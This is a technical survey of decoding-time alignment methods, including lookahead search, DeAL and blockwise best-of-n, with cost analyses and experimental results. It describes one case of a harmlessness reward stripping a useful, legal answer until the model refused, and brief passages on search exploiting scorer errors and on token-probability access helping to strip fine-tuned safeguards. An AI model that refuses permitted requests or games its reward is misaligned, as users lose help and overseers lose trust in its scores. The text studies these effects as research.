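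In *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short lookahead helps a language model score the steps of an unfinished attempt at a task. They drew on model predictive control, an engineering method that simulates several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. Human annotators labelled steps from two tasks, and the model scored the same steps with and without seeing three further steps of text. Lookahead raised the correlation between the model's scores and the human labels from 0.133 to 0.291 on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, but lowered it from 0.417 to 0.376 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

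In the mathematics task, the first wrong step tended to score as well as a correct one, and its score became distinguishable only after a few more steps. Lookahead exposed some of these errors, but it also slightly lowered the scores of correct steps, which then overlapped with those of the ambiguous wrong ones. This may explain the mathematics result. The scorers also differed. A prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the AlfWorld attempts, while the GSM8K score was Llama-3-8B's own probability for the text. Together, the results are evidence that the benefit of depth varies with the task and scorer, but they can't separate the two causes.

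### What lookahead costs

Looking ahead d tokens for each of K candidates at each of T positions requires the base model to generate about K·d·T rollout tokens, all of which are discarded. Looking ahead only once per block of M tokens divides this total by M. Rollouts that run to the end of the response average about half its length, so looking ahead at every token takes about K·T²/2 rollout tokens. The table gives the number of rollout tokens for a 256-token response with K = 8 and one surviving prefix.

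| Lookahead schedule | Rollout tokens | Complete responses for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens deep, at every token | 65,536 | 256 |
| 32 tokens deep, after every block of 32 | 2,048 | 8 |
| To the end, at every token | 261,120 | 1,020 |
| To the end, after every block of 32 | 7,168 | 28 |

A developer who has enough compute for 32-token lookahead at every token therefore has enough for best-of-256. Generating the K rollouts in parallel makes the user's waiting time grow more with d than with K, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

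Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, counted the model calls using three candidates per token and base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Greedy decoding takes one call per output token. Lookahead took about 9 at a depth of 3 and 14 to 15 at a depth of 5, close to the formula's 9 and 15.

The extra calls improved the output. With OPT-13B, the share of CommonGen sentences containing every required concept rose from 60.8% under greedy decoding to 93.1%, while ordinary beam search reached only 63.7%. On prompts from HH-RLHF that try to elicit harmful replies, the share of harmless responses rose from 80.3% to 91.75%. Qwen1.5-7B, which had less room to improve, rose from 91.75% to 97.15%. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rated harmlessness, so the search wasn't optimizing those ratings directly.

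The same paper sped up lookahead by having a small "draft" model write the rollouts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model, Qwen1.5-7B gave 97.3% harmless responses at an estimated 2.4 times speedup. The paper's main method also keeps the draft model's tokens when the base model agrees with them and the reward is high enough. It gave 95.55% harmless responses and was an estimated 5.4 times faster than full lookahead. Both speedups are calculated from the number of calls to each model, weighted by the model's speed, and assume the reward model's running time is negligible. Draft rollouts also estimate how the small model would finish the text, which may differ from how the base model would.

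### Lookahead at equal budget

None of these comparisons gave every method the same amount of computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) did so in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model. They trained a process reward model on rollouts from the base model, so its scores estimate V.

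Their beam search scored each candidate step directly. Their lookahead search first extended each candidate by up to d greedily decoded steps and used the score at the end of that rollout, so beam search is lookahead search with d = 0. They counted N candidates with d-step lookahead as N·(d + 1) samples, so a budget of 256 samples allows 256 candidates without lookahead but only 64 at a depth of 3.

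Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-n. Lookahead search, at depths of 1 and 3, generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues offer two reasons. Rollouts use some of the budget that could otherwise generate more candidates, and stronger search exploits errors in the scorer. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

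Rollouts should also help little in this setting because Snell and colleagues had trained their scorer to judge partial solutions, which left less for lookahead to correct. A true value function stays the same on average as the base model continues the text, so a sampled rollout would only add noise to it, and a greedy rollout would add bias. Lookahead can help only to the extent that the scorer judges longer text more accurately than shorter text. Lookahead has more to correct with a word constraint, because software can check the constraint exactly after the word appears but has little evidence before then.

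The result comes from one base model and one scorer. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best way to use a given amount of compute depends heavily on the base model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

### Tests of depth in 2025 and 2026

The most favourable later evidence comes from *φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The method scores a reasoning step by the probability the base model assigns to the rollout and by how many other rollouts agree with it, so it needs no reward model. Removing the lookahead lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, but also reduced compute. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method averaged 59.5% on six reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% for Monte Carlo tree search, which used nearly three times the compute. A single ordinary response scored 44.9% with about 1/48 of the full method's compute.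 The main comparison has no best-of-n baseline, so it doesn't contradict Snell and colleagues' result.

Xu and colleagues also reduced the number of rollouts. They skipped candidates whose probability was more than one standard deviation below the average. Once 70% of the rollouts at a step fell into one cluster of similar texts, they stopped looking ahead and let the base model finish normally. Both rules reduced compute, and accuracy rose slightly. The researchers attribute this gain to removing distracting rollouts.

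*AdaDec* (2025) found that a short lookahead of five tokens was also enough for code, because code depends strongly on nearby text. The method reranks candidate tokens by the average log-probability of a greedy continuation. Five tokens is close to the best depth found on CommonGen four years earlier. Both methods scored the lookahead with the base model's own probabilities, so neither result establishes how far to look ahead with a reward model.

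Two tests found that extra depth can lower accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) had models forecast eight moves ahead in a checkers puzzle. This improved accuracy on the hardest moves for both o4-mini and GPT-5.2, but it may slightly lower o4-mini's average because forecasting complicates easy moves. o4-mini's forecasts typically became less accurate with distance, while GPT-5.2's usually stayed accurate if its first move was right. *Planner-Guided Recursive Exploration for Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) tested a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On MATH problems, a fixed two-step rollout was less accurate than a one-step search at a comparable budget.

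Using a deeper rollout also assumes that the scorer becomes more reliable as the text gets longer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) found the opposite in mathematics, where its process reward model estimated V poorly and became less reliable deeper into the reasoning. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason: as reasoning gets deeper, noise in the scores makes it more likely that some hopeless prefix scores highly by chance. Both papers concern the length of the reasoning already written, not lookahead depth, but a rollout can cause the same problem because the scorer then judges text deeper in the reasoning.

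Fixed deep lookahead is hard to justify on this evidence. A short lookahead at uncertain points is a better place to start, but it is worth using only if it beats best-of-n with the same number of tokens.

### When a value function makes rollouts unnecessary

Training a value function on rollouts avoids running them for each request. The value function can replace rollouts at decoding time once it predicts the final reward from a prefix alone as accurately as the reward model does by scoring a rollout.

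Whether this saves compute depends on the number of requests. Suppose a developer trains the value model on 10,000 prompts, cuts one response to each prompt at eight points, and samples eight completions of 128 tokens from each cut. These completions total about 82 million tokens. Lookahead of 32 tokens after every block, as in the cost table, takes 2,048 rollout tokens per request. The value model would therefore need to replace lookahead on about 40,000 requests to save as many tokens as its training data took, not counting the compute used to train it.

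The training rollouts should come from the base model that the search will steer. Snell and colleagues first trained a scorer on a public dataset of human-labelled reasoning steps, but found the scorer easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspected a mismatch between GPT-4, which had written the dataset's solutions, and their own model, so they switched to rollouts from their own model. Cinquin and Pleiss likewise found that process reward models generalize poorly to problems unlike their training data.

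Rollouts remain useful when the reward changes from one request to the next, as with a user's list of required words, because there is no time to train a value model for each list. They also suit developers who replace the base model often or have too few requests to justify training a value model. A developer who already has a value model can run the earlier check on prefix scores with and without rollouts to decide whether to add them.

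## DeAL: lookahead with alignment rewards

DeAL (decoding-time alignment) looks ahead at every token, as NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding does, but works with any reward that software can compute from text. The reward can check for keywords or length, or it can come from a reward model for helpfulness or harmlessness. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, released DeAL in 2024 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2025. They designed it so that each user or request could have its own reward.

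### How DeAL chooses a token

The procedure has five steps:

1. Add an alignment prompt to the request, such as an instruction to be harmless or to use no more than ten words.
2. Take the k most probable next tokens from the base model.
3. Extend each of them greedily by a lookahead of d tokens.
4. Score each candidate with c = log P + λh. P is the probability of the text up to and including the candidate token, h is the reward for that text plus its lookahead, and λ sets the weight of the reward.
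5. Append the token with the highest c, discard the lookaheads and return to step 2.

Huang and colleagues call this A* search, but the version in their experiments selects greedily. It keeps a single prefix and never returns to a token it passed over, so the guarantees of A* don't apply.

Keeping one prefix also simplifies the score. The k candidates share all the text before the new token, so the search only has to compare log p(token) + λh. Exponentiating this gives p(token) · exp(λh), which is the weight in the token-level rule of Mudgal and colleagues, with the reward of one greedy lookahead in place of V. Their rule samples a token in proportion to these weights, while DeAL takes the token with the largest weight. In the unicorn example with λ = 1, "Yes" scores log 0.6 + 1 = 0.49 and "No" scores log 0.4 + 3 = 2.08, so DeAL always picks "No". The KL divergence on that token is then log(1/0.4)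 = 0.92 nats, compared with 0.39 nats for sampling.

DeAL counts a keyword only if it appears in the text generated so far or in the lookahead, whereas NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding also gives credit for a keyword that is merely probable in the lookahead. Suppose a sentence must contain "field", "look" and "stand", and h is the share of these words present. After "A field", the token "is" has a probability of 0.30 and leads to a lookahead with no further keywords, so h is 1/3. The token "where" has a probability of 0.10 and leads to "where people stand and look", so h is 1. The search chooses "where" if λ is above log(3)/(2/3), or about 1.65. If neither lookahead contained a new keyword, h would be equal for both and the search would choose the more probable token.

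Huang and colleagues treat two simpler methods as special cases of DeAL. Safety prompting changes the starting text and uses no reward. Reranking generates several complete responses and applies the reward only at the end.

### Keywords and length limits

The first experiments used rewards that a program can check exactly. On CommonGen, the prompt listed the keywords to include, the search compared ten candidate tokens at each step, and each lookahead ran for 32 tokens. DeAL raised the share of sentences containing every keyword from 62% to 80% for Falcon-7B-instruct and from 30% to 51% for Dolly-v2-3B. Other forms of a keyword, such as "sailed" for "sailing", counted as matches.

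A lookahead of 32 tokens is longer than many CommonGen sentences, so the keyword check often ran on a finished sentence. Even so, about half of Dolly's sentences missed a keyword. Given "field", "look" and "stand", Dolly wrote "The field is beautiful today." from the prompt alone and "A field full of flowers looks beautiful." with DeAL. The second sentence adds "look" but still lacks "stand".

The length experiment used 176 news articles from XSUM, a dataset for one-sentence summarization, and set a limit of ten words per summary. DeAL raised the share of Falcon's summaries within the limit from 16% to 73%. Human raters and ChatGPT-3.5 also scored summaries for relevance, coherence and faithfulness to the article.

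These quality scores fell, faithfulness most of all, when the prompt left out the ten-word limit and only the reward enforced it. Huang and colleagues explain that instruction-tuned models tend to write long summaries, so without the instruction, the five candidate tokens at each step rarely lead to a good short summary. The search then has to choose among poor options to meet the limit.

In one of DeAL's examples, Falcon summarized an article about a planned wall hanging on Rob Donn, a poet born in 1714. With the prompt alone, its summary was accurate but too long, at 26 words. With the reward alone, it wrote "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver.", which meets the length limit but gives Donn's year of birth as his year of death. With both, it wrote "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work."

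This weakness applies to any search that draws its candidates from the base model. The reward only affects which of the model's continuations are selected, while the prompt changes which continuations are probable. An instruction in the prompt also takes far less compute than a wider search, so a developer should state the goal there first and use the reward to enforce it.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

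For goals that a program can't check, Huang and colleagues trained three reward models by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, on HH-RLHF. The first was trained on the harmlessness comparisons, the second on the helpfulness comparisons, and the third, the joint model, on both. Each is roughly a fiftieth the size of MPT-7B-instruct, the main base model in these tests, so nearly all the extra compute goes into generating the lookaheads.

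Human annotators judged the responses, which means that the results don't depend on the reward models' own scores. The prompts came from HH-RLHF's separate harmlessness and helpfulness test sets and from HarmfulQ, a set made up entirely of malicious questions. Huang and colleagues also combined the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards in a weighted sum:

h = w₁ · (harmlessness reward) + w₂ · (helpfulness reward)

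| Method, with weights w₁ and w₂ | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Harmless on HH-RLHF | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, no search | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| DeAL, 1 and 0 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, 0.75 and 0.25 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| DeAL, 0.50 and 0.50 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| DeAL, 0.25 and 0.50 | 43% | 40% | 67% |
| DeAL, 0 and 1 | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

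The weights control the trade-off between the two goals. When the search used only the helpfulness reward, 20% of responses to malicious questions were harmless, compared with 63% for a safety prompt without search. The search favors responses with high reward, and helping with a harmful request raises the helpfulness reward.

The joint reward model matched or beat every weighted sum on both harmlessness tests, and only the pure helpfulness reward beat it on helpfulness. This is probably because the right balance depends on the request. A fixed weight applies the same trade-off to requests for a recipe and for stolen goods, whereas a model trained on both kinds of comparison can learn to reward refusals of harmful requests and full answers to ordinary ones. Weighted sums are still useful when users need different balances, because changing a weight requires no training.

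A fixed weight is also hard to choose. In examples from the paper's appendix, MPT-7B-instruct refused to explain how to buy stolen goods once harmlessness had half the weight, but it refused to describe the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi organization only when harmlessness had three quarters. When asked how to express anti-immigration sentiments illegally, the model first gave a list of suggestions. As the harmlessness weight rose, it answered only "You could start a blog." and then refused. The original list contained only legal options, such as writing to a newspaper or attending a rally, so the harmlessness reward removed a useful answer that was already safe. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the change as the model giving less and less information on how to cause harm.

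### Searching during generation or at the end

Huang and colleagues also compared DeAL with beam search followed by reranking with the same kind of reward model. Reranking was generally less effective than safety prompting. They attribute this to well-aligned candidates being harder to find late in generation, whereas DeAL can avoid a bad opening.

In a conversation about oily skin, for example, the base model recommended a gentle face wash and a moisturizer, and the reward model rated this reply the most helpful. DeAL returned the same reply, while reranking returned "Good luck!", presumably because the better reply wasn't among the finished candidates.

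That comparison doesn't show whether DeAL would beat best-of-n. Beam search keeps the most probable texts, which often share much of their wording, so the reward model has few distinct candidates to rank. Independent samples usually differ more and would have been a stronger baseline.

### Combining DeAL with RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model to earn high scores from a reward model. Huang and colleagues used the joint reward model in both RLHF and DeAL to compare applying the same reward during training with applying it during decoding. They ran this test on the smaller Dolly-v2-3B because of limited compute.

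| Method | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Neither RLHF nor DeAL | 33% | 43% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 83% | 33% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 10% | 70% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 83% | 53% |
| RLHF, joint reward | 80% | 70% |
| RLHF and DeAL, joint reward | 93% | 70% |

DeAL alone was about as harmless as RLHF but less helpful. Adding DeAL to the RLHF model raised harmlessness from 80% to 93% and left helpfulness at 70%. Huang and colleagues write that the combination outperformed every other method on both datasets, but in their figures it tied on helpfulness with both RLHF alone and DeAL using the helpfulness reward.

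RLHF and DeAL may complement each other for the same reason the prompt and the length reward did. RLHF makes good continuations more probable, so more of them appear among the k candidates from which DeAL selects. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

Under a prompt meant to get around safeguards, DeAL kept responses harmless 73% of the time, compared with 20% for a safety prompt. However, annotators counted a response as harmful only if it contained directly usable harmful information. Huang and colleagues also warn that the access to token probabilities that DeAL needs could let someone remove safeguards added by fine-tuning.

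### How much the human ratings can support

The percentages in the RLHF comparison and the two adversarial results all match whole numbers of responses out of 30, which suggests that each percentage is based on about 30 rated responses. At that sample size, one response changes a percentage by 3.3 points, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points.

Some of the gaps are too large for this uncertainty to explain. On HarmfulQ, DeAL produced 30 harmless responses (100%), compared with 19 (63%) for the safety prompt. If both methods were equally safe, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, treating the responses as independent samples. The adversarial result, 22 harmless responses against 6, is similarly clear.

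The benefit of adding DeAL to RLHF is much less certain. The combination gave 28 harmless responses and RLHF alone gave 24, but a gap of at least four would occur about a quarter of the time if DeAL added nothing. On the same questions, DeAL alone gave only one more harmless response than RLHF (83% against 80%). The claim that search improves a model already trained with RLHF is plausible but needs a larger test.

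### The missing comparison at equal compute

The constraint experiments don't show whether lookahead is a good use of compute. With ten candidates and 32 tokens of lookahead, DeAL generates up to 320 provisional tokens for every token it keeps. Many CommonGen lookaheads end early because the sentences are short, but the same compute could still generate many complete sentences. A program could then return one that contains all the keywords.

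A simple calculation suggests that baseline might be strong. If every sample from Dolly had a 30% chance of containing all the keywords, whatever the keywords were, at least one of two samples would succeed 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, which equals DeAL's result. For Falcon, with a 62% chance per sample, the figure would be 86%, compared with DeAL's 80%.

These figures are optimistic because extra samples help little with keyword sets on which the model nearly always fails. Random sampling can also lower the success rate of each attempt. Nakshatri and colleagues measured this with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. OPT-13B used every keyword in 60.8% of sentences under greedy decoding, 54.3% under nucleus sampling at p = 0.5, and 37.1% at p = 0.9. Best-of-n might need more than two samples to match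 DeAL, but DeAL uses enough compute to generate far more than two.

Lookahead is easier to justify when the base model almost never meets the constraint by chance, because resampling whole sentences then fails on nearly every attempt. An experiment could test this by sorting keyword sets by the base model's success rate.

### A larger test and faster decoding

Huang and colleagues did not solve the problem of slow decoding. Nakshatri and colleagues, also at Amazon Web Services, tackled it in December 2024. As a baseline, they tested the same kind of full lookahead on 1,000 keyword sets and 2,000 conversations from HH-RLHF. This baseline was simpler than DeAL because it scored candidates by reward alone, without log P. Only the restriction to the three most probable tokens kept its text close to the base model's.

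At this scale, the gains extended beyond OPT-13B and Qwen1.5-7B. With Bloomz-7.1B, lookahead raised the share of harmless responses from 72.1% to 87.6% and the share of sentences containing every keyword from 88.3% to 96.4%. With about 2,000 responses, a rate near 88% has a standard error of less than one point, so chance can't explain the harmlessness gain. Beam search without a reward was much less dependable, raising Bloomz's harmlessness to 78.8% but lowering OPT's from 80.3% to 68.8%. Searching more widely for probable text doesn't reliably produce safer text, which suggests that lookahead's gains came from the reward.

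Harmlessness was also hard to rate in the larger test. Three paid annotators judged each of 200 responses, and all three agreed on only 46% of them. One of the researchers then relabelled 134 responses by hand, and the automatic safety judge had an F1 score of 94% against the corrected labels. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were flagged correctly with the share of responses needing a flag that got one. DeAL used different annotators, but similar disagreement among them would add to the uncertainty from its small samples.

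The faster method starts from the observation that most tokens don't need a comparison between candidates. It works in these steps:

1. A small draft model greedily writes three tokens for the keyword task, or five for harmlessness.
2. The base model checks all of them in one pass and accepts those before the first token on which it disagrees.
3. The reward function scores the accepted text.
4. If the base model accepted enough tokens and the reward is high enough, the search keeps all the accepted tokens at once.
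5. If the base model rejected too many, it can write a token of its own, which the search keeps if a draft lookahead from it earns enough reward.
6. If the reward is still too low, the search compares the base model's three most probable next tokens, using lookaheads from the draft model.

The method therefore runs full comparisons only where ordinary text fails the reward threshold. On the harmlessness task, with OPT-13B as the base model and the 125-million-parameter OPT as the draft, it needed 0.56 base-model calls per token, compared with 14.7 for full lookahead. It was an estimated 12 times faster, but the share of harmless responses fell from 91.75% to 87.85%.

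The keyword task was harder to speed up without losing quality. The same pair of models was about 5.5 times faster, but the share of sentences with every keyword fell from 93.1% to 79.8%, erasing about 40% of lookahead's gain over greedy decoding. Having the draft model write the lookaheads at every token was almost as fast and reached 81.7%, so the additional steps brought little benefit on this task.

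Across all tested pairs, the faster method took an estimated 1.2 to 4.3 times as long as greedy decoding. That makes lookahead more practical for a live product, though the method adds thresholds that developers must tune for each task and pair of models. The draft and base models must also share a vocabulary, so they usually have to come from the same family.

Nakshatri and colleagues measured harmlessness but not helpfulness, so their faster method could produce less helpful responses without their results showing it. In one of their examples, a user asked where to dump several kinds of waste. With full lookahead, Bloomz suggested calling city hall, while with the faster method it answered "No, I'm not," which is harmless but useless. A developer who speeds up lookahead should therefore measure both helpfulness and harmlessness, as Huang and colleagues did, but on a sample closer in size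 to that of Nakshatri and colleagues.

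## Blockwise best-of-n

DeAL uses most of its compute on lookaheads that it discards. Blockwise best-of-n needs no lookahead, because a value function trained in advance scores each block as soon as the base model writes it. Mudgal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released the method in 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024.

### How the search works

Blockwise best-of-n is the common loop from the first section with one surviving prefix and no lookahead. In each round, the base model generates K blocks of M tokens each, and the search keeps the block with the highest value V. The search stops when the kept block contains the end token.

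Here is the search on the unicorn question with K = 4, short blocks and invented scores:

| Round 1 | Score | Round 2 | Score | Round 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, unicorns were considered | 1.1 | , so nobody ever caught one. (ends) | 2.9 | that used dogs and nets | 2.7 |
| No. Unicorns are mythical creatures | 2.8 | that lived in dense forests | 1.5 | in which a maiden tamed them. (ends) | 3.4 |
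| Medieval people believed in unicorns | 2.2 | , but medieval books described hunts | 3.2 | as if they were real events | 3.0 |
| Medieval hunters caught unicorns by | 0.7 | with a single horn on | 2.6 | and sold the horns as medicine | 3.1 |

The user sees "No. Unicorns are mythical creatures, but medieval books described hunts in which a maiden tamed them." In round 2, a finished answer scored 2.9 and an unfinished one scored 3.2, so the search kept the unfinished one and continued. Comparing the two scores is fair only if both estimate the final reward, so the method needs a value function.

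Mudgal and colleagues trained the scorer V in two ways. CD-FUDGE, which adapts the earlier FUDGE method, samples a response from the base model and trains the scorer to predict that response's reward from each of its prefixes. CD-Q trains the scorer to match the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end token. In the earlier example, "Yes" (60%) leads to a reward of 1 and "No" (40%) to a reward of 3. For the empty prefix, CD-FUDGE trains on a 1 or a 3, depending on the sample, while CD-Q trains on 1.8 once its later predictions are right. Both methods train toward the same V, but CD-FUDGE's targets are noisier.

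### The KL bound

Choosing one block is a small best-of-K, so the bound for best-of-n applies to each choice:

KL(blockwise ‖ base) ≤ (log K − (K−1)/K) · (average number of blocks per response)

Beirami and colleagues prove this one block at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, so the log-ratio between the steered and base probabilities is a sum with one term per block. The KL divergence is the average of that sum, and each block adds at most log K − (K−1)/K.

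With K = 4 and eight blocks of 32 tokens, the bound is 8 × 0.64 = 5.1 nats. Best-of-n needs about 440 complete responses to reach the same bound, whereas blockwise search generates only four responses' worth of tokens.

The formula gives only an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far lower. The proof holds for any scorer, even one that ranks blocks at random. Random ranking would leave the output distribution unchanged, so the divergence would be zero, but the bound would still be 5.1 nats. The bound is also loose where the text is predictable, because the K candidates are then often identical and choosing among them changes nothing. Identical candidates are more common with short blocks than with whole responses.

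Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, give some idea of how loose the bound on divergence can be. They ran blockwise best-of-16 on Gemma-2-2B with 16-token blocks, for which the bound was about 28 nats. They then fine-tuned the same base model on the search's responses. The tuned model had a measured divergence of 8.5 nats and a win rate of 57.9%, almost as high as the search's 59.1%. This is only a hint that the search's true divergence was well below 28 nats, because a tuned model needn't reproduce the search exactly.

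In the experiments below, Mudgal and colleagues plotted reward against the KL bound for best-of-n and blockwise search, but against measured KL for the models they had retrained. Because the bound is loose, their plots tend to understate the reward that the search methods achieve at a given KL.

### Why it isn't the exact solution

The token-level rule that Mudgal and colleagues derived gives each continuation a weight of exp(λV), so the size of the differences between scores matters. Sampling from the four blocks of round 1 with these weights and λ = 1 would select "No. Unicorns are mythical creatures" 54% of the time and "Medieval people believed in unicorns" 30% of the time. Blockwise best-of-n always picks the first of these, and would do so even if their scores were 2.8 and 2.79, because it uses only the ranking. K and the number of blocks determine how strongly it steers, and no setting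 of them reproduces the exponential weights in general.

Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge this but use the method anyway because, in practice, best-of-n often gave better trade-offs between reward and KL divergence than methods designed to optimize that trade-off. They also cite a proof in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) that best-of-n approaches the optimal solution as responses get longer, if n grows exponentially with the length. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens, neither of which is true of a real language model.

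Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relaxed the first assumption. Their model chooses each token according to a fixed window of earlier text, and the reward is a sum of local scores. The divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimum still shrinks to zero, but the total divergence could keep growing, more slowly than the length of the response.

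They also showed that, for a single draw from a continuous range of outputs, the two distributions are identical only if the reward rises with the logarithm of an output's percentile rank under the base model. The exponential of the scaled reward is then the percentile raised to the power n − 1, which is the best-of-n density from the first section. There is no reason to expect a reward model trained on human preferences to have that shape.

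These theorems do not account for errors in the reward model. Sriraman and Block allow for a learned reward model with errors, and prove that a simple variant of best-of-n eliminates reward hacking and remains optimal by win rate. All of these results concern complete responses and do not cover a series of choices between unfinished ones, so the case for the blockwise version depends on experiments.

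### Response length

The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the smallest, PaLM 2-XXS, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorers. The first test rewarded long replies in Reddit conversations, with r = log(length/1024). Length is an artificial goal, but software can measure it exactly, so a high score can't come from an error in the reward model.

Blockwise search with the CD-Q scorer matched the trade-off of best-of-n with far fewer samples. At K = 6, it produced replies about as long as those from best-of-50, at about the same KL bound. The bound is 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats per block at K = 6, which is consistent with about three blocks per reply. For replies of equal length, the search generates roughly an eighth as many tokens as best-of-50. It also beat the three methods that retrain the model: PPO, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with extra protection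 against overfitting).

CD-FUDGE failed at choosing blocks in this test, though it worked well as a token-by-token scorer. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues had both scorers predict the length of finished replies. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, which the researchers suspect caused the failure.

Choosing the highest-scoring block is sensitive to such noise, since a block can score highest because the scorer overrated it. Suppose two blocks differ by 1 in true value. If the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, it ranks the blocks correctly 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.25, that rises to more than 99%. Token-level sampling may suffer less because it compares prefixes that differ in one token, and the scorer probably makes similar errors on such prefixes, which cancel out.

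The failure doesn't rule out this kind of training. CD-FUDGE did well when used blockwise in the next experiment, and Son and colleagues trained their scorers the same way.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries

For the second test, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, judged whether each steered reply was more helpful and harmless than one from the unsteered base model. Token-by-token steering barely improved on the rival methods. Blockwise search with either scorer beat the base model far more often than PPO and IPO did at the same KL divergence, but neither version matched best-of-n.

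Summaries of Reddit posts gave the same order. Blockwise search with CD-Q beat IPO and fell short of best-of-n.

A check on the scorers helps explain the shortfall. Mudgal and colleagues used them to pick the reply that people had preferred in 1,500 pairs of complete replies:

| Scorer | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
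| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the prefix scorers kept only about three fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance. With 1,500 pairs, the standard error is a little over one point, so the eight-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, but the two prefix scorers are indistinguishable. The test also used finished replies, and accuracy is probably lower still on the unfinished text scored during search.

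Best-of-n scores complete responses with the reward model itself, while blockwise search selects more often but with a less accurate scorer. On these two tasks, the more frequent selection didn't make up for the scorer's lower accuracy. It did on the length task, where CD-Q predicted the reward well. A developer should therefore compare the scorer with the reward model on complete responses before attributing poor results to the search. Mudgal and colleagues describe a good result on this check as necessary but not sufficient.

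The scorers did no better on their training pairs than on the test pairs, so overfitting can't explain their low accuracy. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to noise in the training data and suggest using learning methods better suited to noisy rewards.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that another cause is that a scorer trained only on the base model's responses is inaccurate on the better text that a guided search reaches. They sampled four responses per prompt, trained a scorer on them, used it to steer the model and then trained it again on the steered responses. In tests on dialogue with Llama-3-8B, using a beam search over blocks, the average reward was about 2.7 with a FUDGE-style scorer, 2.8 after the first round of their training and 3.1 after the second. GPT-4 preferred the steered replies to the base model's in 77.5% of cases,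 compared with 64.9% for FUDGE. After the second round, the scorer predicts the reward if the steering continues, which is closer to what will happen in the search.

### A new base model, or a tuned one

In theory, each new base model needs its own value function. Mudgal and colleagues tested this by using the CD-Q scorer they had trained for PaLM 2-XXS to steer PaLM 2-S on length and PaLM 2-XS on helpfulness and harmlessness. It performed on par with best-of-n in both cases. On helpfulness and harmlessness, that is a better result than the scorer achieved with its own base model, and they don't explain why.

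Liu and colleagues later found similar transfer among Llama models. Their scorer, trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, raised average reward by 11.8 points for that model, 11.5 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Rechecking the scorer may therefore be enough when switching models within a family, although neither paper compared the borrowed scorer with one retrained for the new model. Neither paper tested transfer between families.

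The scorer also worked on a DPO-tuned version of the base model. At a total divergence of about 5 nats, the tuned model with K = 8 gave about the same win rate as blockwise search on the base model with K = 32. The total is an estimate that adds the divergence from DPO to the divergence from the search, each of which contributed half.

The KL bound explains why K falls so much. Each block adds up to 2.50 nats at K = 32 and 1.20 nats at K = 8, so when the search has to supply only about half the drift, it needs a quarter of the samples. In another comparison, the tuned model with K = 4 matched the untuned model with K = 32 at a 70% win rate. Combining DPO with blockwise search gave the best trade-off overall, though only narrowly at larger divergences. Its main benefit is that each request takes less compute, but it requires a DPO training run.

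### The same number of samples

Blockwise search generates K candidates for every block, whereas DPO generates one response, so a direct comparison gives the search an advantage. Mudgal and colleagues therefore added best-of-n to DPO, with the same K. On length, blockwise search without DPO still had a better trade-off at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. They conclude that blockwise search is strictly better than DPO even at a fixed throughput.

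The result on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scorer was weaker, doesn't support so broad a claim. Blockwise search and best-of-n both started from the DPO model with K = 4, and they performed equally well. Blockwise search is clearly the better use of a fixed number of samples on length, where the scorer was accurate.

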